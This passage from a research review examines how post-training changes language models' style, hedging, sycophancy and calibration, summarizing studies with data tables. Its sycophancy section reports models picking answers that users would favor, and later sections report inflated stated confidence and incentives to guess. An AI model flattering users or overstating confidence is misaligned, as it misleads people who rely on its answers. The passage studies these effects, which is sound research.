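Standing instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to that of several GPT-4 models than to its own style with a short prompt. A study that compares a base model without such instructions to a chatbot in its usual product may partly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

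### Matching the opening and the length

One solution is to have models continue the same human-written openings and keep only continuations of similar length. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 100 openings each from essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, fiction and opinion pieces. They compared the human author's continuation of each opening with one from a base model and one from its finished assistant, discarding model continuations more than 20% longer or shorter than the human one.

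The base model and the assistant needed different prompts. The researchers gave the base model an opening of 75 to 100 tokens, sometimes after a line such as "The following is a short story." They asked the assistant to write the piece, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the same opening. They cut this shared opening from both texts before measuring them.

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Since both sets of texts are machine-written, what the detectors recognize comes mostly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, or from the prompt. The detectors' makers probably also trained them mainly on chatbots' writing, which would make base models' text harder to detect even when it reads oddly.

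To test the effect of the prompt, Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models identical openings with no instruction. The assistant in each pair still had a higher detection rate, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. So the prompt doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may explain a good part of it for Qwen. The control is flawed because the assistants wrote noticeably worse without an instruction.

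The researchers also used a measure that doesn't depend on detectors. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In news articles, the average run was 11.7 words for the human authors, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the assistants. The order was the same for all five kinds of writing, though in opinion pieces the base models and assistants were close (5.1 and 4.8). The human figures are inflated because the collection includes some of the same sources as the test texts. This doesn't affect the gap between the base models and the assistants, but that gap doesn't measure honesty, since a writer with unusual phrasing would also score low.

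Milička and colleagues used a method from linguistics that shows what kind of writing the assistants have moved toward, which neither of the previous measures does. The method counts dozens of grammatical features, groups those that tend to occur together, and scores a text on six scales, such as narrative versus non-narrative. The researchers split texts from a collection of British English after 500 words, had each model continue the first part, and compared the continuation with the real second part.

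The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors. On average, it deviated from them about as much as the two halves of a human text normally differ from each other. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the scale for explicit reference. Most assistants failed on that scale because they spelled out references that a person would leave to context.

One of the six scales is called "overt expression of persuasion", but its score depends on grammar, such as the use of "must", "should" and infinitives. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a text is meant to persuade. Even davinci-002 differed significantly from the human authors on this scale. The instruction-tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, which all received nearly the same score. If they scored alike on every scale, the texts themselves may be alike, for instance because the model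 gave the same stock refusal each time.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do LLMs write like humans?* by measuring related linguistic features in texts from Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The instruction-tuned models differed more from human writers than the base models did. For example, they used present participle clauses (as in "she left, slamming the door") two to five times as often as people. Like most of the comparisons in this section so far, this one compares only a base model with a finished assistant, so it can't separate the effects of imitating demonstrations from those of preference training.

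### Fiction at four checkpoints

Li and colleagues made that separation possible by testing OLMo at four points in training: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a last stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They cut each story at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length, and every checkpoint wrote five continuations from each cut.

A neural network maps each sentence to a point based on its style, ignoring its subject as far as possible. The distance between two collections of text measures how poorly their points overlap, with 0 meaning they coincide. The table shows the results for 3,023 *New Yorker* stories. "Tense sentences" are sentences a classifier labeled as expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict, and "variety" is the spread among the five continuations of the same opening.

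| Writer | Distance from human style | Tense sentences | Variety (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0 | 41.0% | |
| Base model | 0.24 | 79.2% | 1.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.41 | 36.6% | 0.83 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 22.0% | 0.37 |
| After the last stage | 0.52 | 20.7% | 0.43 |

Distance increased most at the fine-tuning stage, before any preference training, by 0.16 compared with 0.13 at the DPO stage. The difference between these increases is within the margin of error, and the fine-tuning increase includes the effect of the new prompt.

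The size of the fine-tuning step also depends on how much of the story the model is given. The base model's distance fell from 0.30 with 40% of the story to 0.17 with 90%, while the fine-tuned model's stayed between 0.39 and 0.44. The fine-tuning step therefore grew from 0.12 to 0.27. The base model seems to imitate an author better the more text it is given, while the fine-tuned model seems to write in much the same way regardless.

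The base model wrote nearly twice as many tense sentences as the human authors. Fine-tuning lowered the share by 43 percentage points, to within 5 points of the human share, though about 10 points of that drop may be due to the instruction in the prompt. DPO then made a smaller change, but it moved the model away from human writing, to 19 points below the human share. A study that compared only the base model and the finished assistant would have found a fall of 58 points and missed that the fine-tuned model was closest to the human authors.

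Variety fell mainly at the DPO stage, where it dropped by more than half. This is the least confounded of the three results, because the fine-tuned and DPO versions had the same prompts and the result doesn't depend on a comparison with human authors. It also fits the odds formula for ideal training. However, Li and colleagues did not examine the training data, and the Olmo 3 pairs showed that "preferred" answers in such data may never have been judged.

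Two other collections, one of 230 stories from writing workshops and one of 100 stories self-published on the site StoryStar, complicate the idea that training makes fiction less human.

| Stories | Base | Fine-tuned | DPO | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Writing workshops | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| StoryStar | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

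On the workshop stories, each training stage brought the model's style closer to that of the human authors, while on StoryStar hardly anything changed. Post-training moved OLMo toward the style of ordinary amateur fiction, which is far from that of *The New Yorker* but is still a human style. Whether a habit counts as a departure from human writing therefore depends on which human writers the model is compared with.

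### Contradicting what nobody said

"Not X, but Y" is closer to a rhetorical tactic than sentence grammar is. It can correct a misconception, but a writer who uses it badly rejects a view that nobody holds, which makes an ordinary remark sound like an insight. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts.

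Five commercial models used this tactic 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.9 in a collection of human writing. Twelve checkpoints of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used it 0 to 1.4 times, and ten of them were below 0.5. The commercial models are also newer and probably much larger, so their higher rates can't be attributed to how much preference training they had. The human figure is unreliable too, because it is based on only 38 occurrences in answers to different questions.

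The twelve checkpoints come from five model families, so the researchers could follow the phrase through training. It became more common at all seven steps they could measure. Two families have a checkpoint after DPO, and in both, the rate rose more with DPO than with fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, it rose by 0.02 per 10,000 characters with fine-tuning and by 0.15 with DPO. In OLMo 2, it rose by 0.08 with fine-tuning and by 0.12 with DPO.

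These numbers are very small. A rise of 0.15 is one extra use in about 65,000 characters, so a few repetitive answers can change the result. In OLMo 2, excluding answers cut off at the length limit turns the rise with fine-tuning into a fall.

Peng and colleagues then searched the preference data used to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The phrase appeared in 86 preferred and 75 rejected answers among 272,000 Tülu pairs, and in 253 preferred and 200 rejected answers among 377,000 OLMo pairs. The difference disappears after adjusting for the length of the answers and how much Chinese they contain. The adjusted odds ratios are 0.95 for Tülu and 1.04 for OLMo, and neither differs reliably from 1. If DPO did make the phrase more common, the phrase may have risen along with some other trait that was more common in the preferred answers.

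Reward models can still score answers higher for the phrase itself. The researchers took answers in which the correction served no purpose and changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". Three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties, one favored it less strongly, and one favored the new order. None of the five was used to train the twelve checkpoints, so this is only a possible explanation for the habit.

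The researchers also examined the phrase's function in each answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 307 uses by the commercial models, and the researchers checked its labels. It classified 52.8% of the uses as unnecessary, either because nothing in the context suggested X or because the answer had already addressed it. For example, in a comment on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, a model wrote that he was champion not because he had finally won but because of twenty years of effort, although nobody had suggested the first explanation. Of 33 human uses, 33.3% were unnecessary.

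The commercial models overuse the phrase by a factor of up to nine, but only four of the 307 uses were false, illogical or attributed a view to someone who didn't hold it. Counting every use as misleading would therefore overstate the number of misleading statements by a factor of almost 80. The labels are debatable, since two trained linguists who sorted 100 uses into needed, unnecessary and defective agreed on only 77, but no plausible amount of disagreement would eliminate a difference that large.

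### Large averages and small samples

Not everyone accepts that post-training is responsible for the way chatbots write. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) gave 13 models the same 15 essay instructions and counted 24 features in their output, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". Mahapatra then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large sample of training text, and averaged the 24 ratios.

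| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but none of the four changes is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training isn't the cause of the "AI voice", though the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

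The test is weak because a few features dominate the average. OLMo 1B's instruction-tuned version used headings 2,097 times as often as its reference text, where they are extremely rare. That one ratio accounts for more than 80% of the model's average of 104.6. Because the ratios vary so much between features, even a thirteenfold rise in the average isn't statistically significant. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would keep headings from outweighing the other 23 features.

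The reference text is also a problem because it is a broad sample that includes stories, forum posts and computer code, while the models wrote only essays. People write "in conclusion" more often in an essay than in a forum post. Mahapatra accepts that this difference in genre causes much of the effect. A matched opening removes the difference, but the base models in this study were not given one and had to respond to instructions they had never been trained to follow.

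In the Llama 3.1 8B pair, the average fell slightly. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) also found a decrease in a smaller study of the same model. The base and instruction-tuned versions each wrote ten essays of roughly 1,000 words. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruction-tuned model used none in 9,241. Formatting such as headings and bold type fell from 28 instances to 5.

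The base model's essays contained only four em dashes, and the instruction-tuned version's contained none. If both versions used them at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time, and more often if em dashes tended to cluster in the same essay. The instruction-tuned version's zero is better supported, because two instruction-tuned Llama models also produced none in about 40,000 words of other tests. So the instruction-tuned version does avoid em dashes, but how often the base model uses them is uncertain.

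Other companies' models ended up with different rates of em dash use, and may have changed in the opposite direction. In Freeburg's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.2 in eight published essays by people. The later GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. OpenAI has not released a base version of either model, so nobody outside the company can tell at which stage of training the habit grew. Freeburg attributes the differences to RLHF but uses the term for all post-training, including fine-tuning.

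### Habits inherited from the training text

A habit that becomes more common during reinforcement learning may already have been in the model. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish inherited habits from new ones, using the word "wait". Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often use it before they recheck a step ("Wait, is that correct?"). Many people believed that models learned this habit from reinforcement learning.

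The method is to take base models that never use the word "wait" and train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct answers. If training creates the habit, it should appear in these models too. In 17 of 18 such runs, use of the word stayed close to zero, although accuracy in mathematics rose by a median of 43 percentage points. One model with 32 billion parameters went from 11% to 91% correct and used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

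The habit did appear when models learned from written examples. Of 14 models fine-tuned on other models' reasoning from a base that lacked the word, 13 began using it. In Olmo 3 7B, the habit appeared earlier, during base training. The rate rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after the main part of that training to 4.0 after the next part, which included written-out reasoning. Researchers who started with the released base model would have found the word already in use and might have assumed that all base models use it.

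Reinforcement learning could still make an inherited habit more common. In Olmo 3, it raised the word's rate from 5.1 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own recipe, the word did not become more common, so the outcome depends on the details of training. The general pattern fits the odds formula, under which training can't make a habit more common if it never occurs to begin with.

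Researchers could use the same design to study rhetorical tactics, with some changes. No base model is free of unsupported claims, so they would have to compare base models with high and low starting rates. They would also need people to label the answers. When Kou and colleagues used a language model to label whether other models were revising their reasoning, its labels sometimes showed the opposite trend from human labels.

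Base models may also have inherited some of their habits from chatbots. In Mahapatra's data, the model that used "delve into" most was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. It used the phrase 178 times as often as the reference text, in which it occurs only about 18 times in 30 million tokens. Part of the reason is surely that the model was writing essays. Another may be that it learned from web pages that chatbots had written. Milička and colleagues say this can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. They compare the older davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. Comparisons that use a newer base model may understate the effects of post-training, because the base model may already have picked up some of them from its training text.

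### Sycophancy before any ratings

Sycophancy affects what an answer claims as well as how it sounds, and researchers have argued for years about whether base models are sycophantic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave Anthropic's models short biographies that revealed a user's views, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more likely to pick the answer the user would favor.

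The amount of RLHF made little difference to how sycophantic the models were, even between those with none and those with a lot. This suggested that RLHF had failed to remove existing sycophancy, though it might also have helped to preserve it.

This result, like others from prompting base models, is hard to interpret. Given a conversation between a user and an assistant, a base model predicts what such an assistant would say next. Its answer depends on the conversations in its training text, so it may agree with a liberal user simply because people in conversations often share each other's politics.

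Later tests on other base models gave different results from the first. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's models and reported the result in a forum post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. Some of OpenAI's further-trained models were sycophantic. The two companies' base models were trained on different text, which may fully explain the different results, but neither company had published enough about its data for anyone to check.

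In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. Larger models were more sycophantic, as Perez and colleagues had found, and fine-tuning the models to follow instructions increased sycophancy further. That fine-tuning used example answers and no ratings, so imitation alone can make a model more sycophantic. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 model likewise gave in to some objections before the DPO stage that Blank and colleagues studied.

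## Why counts of hedging and expressed confidence disagree

Some studies find that language models hedge more after preference training, while others find that it leaves them more confident than their accuracy warrants. Both findings can be right because the researchers mostly measure different things. The first group counts words such as "might" and "appears", while the second usually compares a model's accuracy with a probability that users never see. A model might answer "This appears to be a viola" all 50 times someone asks about the same picture. Its wording is cautious, but a researcher who measures confidence by consistency would score it at 100%.

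### A count that more than doubled

The clearest rise in hedging is in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open assistant that answers questions about images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) trained it with DPO on pairs of answers that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had rated. (This is a different team from the one behind the shop experiment.) They counted hedges in its answers to three sets of test questions, and the table shows the totals across all three.

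| Phrase | Before DPO | After DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appears to" | 798 | 1,681 | 2.1 |
| "seems to" | 100 | 407 | 4.1 |
| "suggests" or "suggesting" | 118 | 364 | 3.1 |
| "possibly" | 481 | 593 | 1.2 |
| All hedges | 1,874 | 4,263 | 2.3 |

The starting model, which the paper calls "base", was already an assistant, so the increase comes from an extra round of training. Tactic frequency, the share of answers with at least one hedge, would understate the change. On AMBER, the test set with the most hedges, this share rose only from 79% to 98%, while the number of hedges more than doubled.

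Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the judge's stylistic preferences. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. They also rewrote 96 of the starting model's answers without changing what they described. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image" and an empty closing sentence to each answer. Three newer judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) each scored the rewritten answers about 0.2 points higher, on averages of a little over 2.

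The rewriting changed three things at once, so it doesn't show that the judges favored the hedges themselves. Rewarding a hedge also isn't always a bias. If a picture contains no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is arguably a smaller error than "there is a dog". The ratio of 1.48 may also reflect differences in answer quality, because 12 different models wrote the answers in the pairs. If the better models also hedge more, a judge that ignored wording would still prefer answers with more hedges.

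The team then relabeled answers from the same pool by scoring how well the image supports each one. With these labels, the preferred answers contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, so the preference for hedging came from GPT-4V's ratings, not from the pool. The team also trained a copy of LLaVA on the new labels but reported hedge counts only for its training pairs. Counting hedges in that copy's answers would be a good test of whether GPT-4V's ratings caused the rise in hedging.

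### Which words count as hedges

Mahapatra's study of style in 13 models seems to show the opposite. On average, the models used hedging words at 83% of the rate in human writing. But the study compares models with people, not models before and after preference training, and five of the 13 are base models. The comparison also depends on which human writing is used. Hedging words made up 0.127% of one reference collection and 0.165% of the other, a larger difference than the one between the models and people.

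Mahapatra counted only "might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps" and "maybe". That list would have included "possibly", which rose by a fifth in LLaVA's answers, but not "seems to", which quadrupled. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a longer list that includes "seems", "appears", "probably" and "likely". It doesn't count hedges that closely follow a word such as "not", and it counts words of certainty, such as "clearly", separately. Both lists would count "could" in "she could swim at four", where it expresses no doubt.

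### Calibration at different stages of training

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. People usually cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the claim that post-training damages calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it to argue that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. That argument doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF.

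In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared training stages on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the measure of the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, base models that answered without written-out reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, one from each training stage, the DPO version was clearly worse calibrated than the base and fine-tuned versions.

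One explanation is that preference training lacks the built-in correction for overconfidence that text prediction provides. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict better by moving some of that probability elsewhere. Training on text prediction should lead the model to make this easy improvement, and so should supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of objective.

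*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as "preference collapse", in which the model favors one answer more strongly than the raters did, whether or not it is correct. The odds formula for ideal training shows how this can happen. Suppose a model dates a poster to 1962 in 60% of its answers and to 1964 in the other 40%, and each date is right as often as the model gives it. A judge who can't tell which is right gives one of them an extra point for style. With β at 0.5, training raises the favored date from 60% to 92% of answers if it is 1962, or from 40% to 83% if it is 1964, so the model becomes far more consistent without learning anything about the poster.

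A newer comparison gives less support to the simple claim that preference training causes overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data by three methods. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the model's answer options or, for open questions, from the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

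| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their results support this only for DPO, and only on one of the two measures. Compared with the starting model, both methods reduced calibration error, while DPO lowered the AUROC and GRPO left it almost unchanged. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so some of the damage may have happened earlier. The questions came from benchmarks with known answers, so the experiment tests the training methods, not the effect of training for approval.

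The DPO result on grade-school mathematics shows why one measure isn't enough. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% and calibration error fell from 0.069 to 0.047, but the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy overall but much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Fine-tuning also improved calibration more than GRPO in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). It cut calibration error to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation, while GRPO left most confidence scores close to 1, as in the starting model. But fine-tuning for longer doesn't reliably help. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), calibration was worse after the last pass through the training data than after the first in 110 of 216 cases, about as many as expected by chance, and only two of those differences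 were statistically significant.

The timing of the measurement matters too, at least for models that reason in writing. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) took a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning and measured its confidence before it began to reason. The average AUROC over four mathematics tests was 0.526, barely better than chance.

### Confidence as a number

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, the models gave a score of 95 or more on 91.7% of answers, although most of the models were right only 59–76% of the time. Two models never gave a score below 50.

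Cacioli had no figure for the base model because it didn't state its confidence when prompted. The best evidence about training stages is still Leng and colleagues' experiment, in which Llama 3 8B was already very overconfident before any RLHF.

The models' scores did carry some information. When Cacioli averaged them across models, harder questions received lower scores (a correlation of 0.50). But little of that information is usable when nearly every answer gets the same score. Reinforcement learning meant to calibrate stated confidence can run into the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that calibration error fell during such training while the AUROC got worse, and that the models tried only a few different confidence values per question.

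### Whether "perhaps" means anything

Uncertainty words could still be useful if a model used each one at a consistent level of confidence, even if people would use it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and calculated

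$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{sampled answers that contradict the sentence}}{\text{all sampled answers}}$$

If three of ten further answers contradict "It was perhaps built in 1890", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The model's confidence for the word "perhaps" is the average over all sentences that contain it.

These averages were close together, with a standard deviation within each dataset that was typically only 8–29% of their mean, depending on the model. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings of the phrases on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88 when sentences with no hedge counted as a category, but only 0.27 when they were excluded. Whether this model hedged at all was therefore informative, but its choice between "perhaps" and "probably" was much less so. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use some of the phrases automatically, regardless of how uncertain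 they are.

Liu and Cohan told the models to use an uncertainty phrase when unsure, so hedges that models use without being asked may be even less informative. They tested only RLHF-trained models, so their results can't show whether preference training weakened the link. They also measured consistency rather than truth, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

### Four things under one name

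Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate four kinds of expression. Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a concert poster and asks what year the poster is from.

| Kind | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Real doubt | "The last digit is smudged, so it may be 1962." | It disappears when the photograph is clear |
| Evasive qualifier | "Posters like this can date from various periods." | It replaces the year even when the year is legible |
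| Routine disclaimer | "Based on the image, this appears to be a poster." | It comes with nearly every answer, easy or hard |
| Numerical confidence | "I am 95% sure." | It can be checked against the share of such answers that are right |

A word list groups the first three together and omits the fourth. The probabilities in most calibration studies belong to none of the four, because they aren't part of the answer.

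LLaVA's new hedges look mostly like routine disclaimers, since almost every answer on AMBER contained a hedge after training. The share of AMBER answers that described something absent from the image fell only slightly, from 35.6% to 32.7%. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues didn't report whether the hedges applied to those errors, so some hedges may have expressed real doubt. The weasel words that increased in the shop experiment are closer to evasive qualifiers, though some may have been honest.

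A model can hedge twice as often after training even as its hedges become useless. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions before and after training and gets 30 wrong both times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | 18 | 18 |
| Hedged and right | 12 | 42 |
| Plain and wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Plain and right | 58 | 28 |
| Error rate of hedged answers | 60% | 30% |
| Error rate of plain answers | 17% | 30% |

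Before training, a hedge was a useful warning, because hedged answers were more than three times as likely to be wrong as unhedged ones. Training then added a hedge to 30 right answers and changed nothing else. The number of hedged answers doubled from 30 to 60, but a hedge no longer helped the user tell right answers from wrong ones. With a hedge treated as low confidence, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.5.

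A model could hedge twice as often after preference training and remain just as overconfident. If it claims to be 95% sure of every answer but gets only 70% right, both before and after training, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points each time. One researcher could correctly report that it hedges twice as much, and another that it is still badly overconfident.

Training can also make expressed doubt a better sign of error. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that expressed high confidence in both right and wrong answers. After calibration training, it expressed uncertainty more often when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Much of the information needed to express this uncertainty had already been inside the model, but its answers did not reflect it.

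### Testing the explanations

Hedging can increase even when the subject isn't controversial. LLaVA's hedging more than doubled on descriptions of images, and after the shop training, weasel words rose about equally on political questions and on the broader test set. The topic of the question could still help explain the disagreement, because a model might hedge about politics and state facts flatly, but none of these studies compares political and factual questions before and after ordinary preference training.

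The type of judge may better explain the disagreement. GPT-4V preferred answers with more hedges, whereas the human raters in the text datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched slightly disliked them. But the tasks and answers also differed, and people might want more caution in a description of a blurry photograph than in an answer that names a capital city. To test this fairly, researchers could have people and models judge the same pairs of answers, train a copy of the same assistant on each set of choices, and compare how often each copy hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.

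Rewarding correct answers can make a model sound confident even when no judge favors confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average instead of zero. A model trained under this rule should learn to guess, even if human raters would have preferred that it admit ignorance.

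Safety training that rewards caution could add disclaimers, especially to medical and legal answers. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by comparing copies of a model trained with and without safety data. If safety training is responsible, the copy trained with safety data should add disclaimers when answering easy medical questions as well as hard ones, but add few when answering geography questions.

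LLaVA's published counts of qualifiers are raw totals, not rates per word, so longer answers could raise them. But length alone can't explain the pattern, because it should have made every phrase more common by about the same factor, and "possibly" rose 1.2-fold while "seems to" rose 4.1-fold.

Length may matter more on MMHal-Bench, where the share of answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. If each sentence had kept the same independent chance of containing a hedge, answers would have to be about seven times as long to produce that rise. Such an increase may be plausible, since one of the starting model's answers was only "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty."
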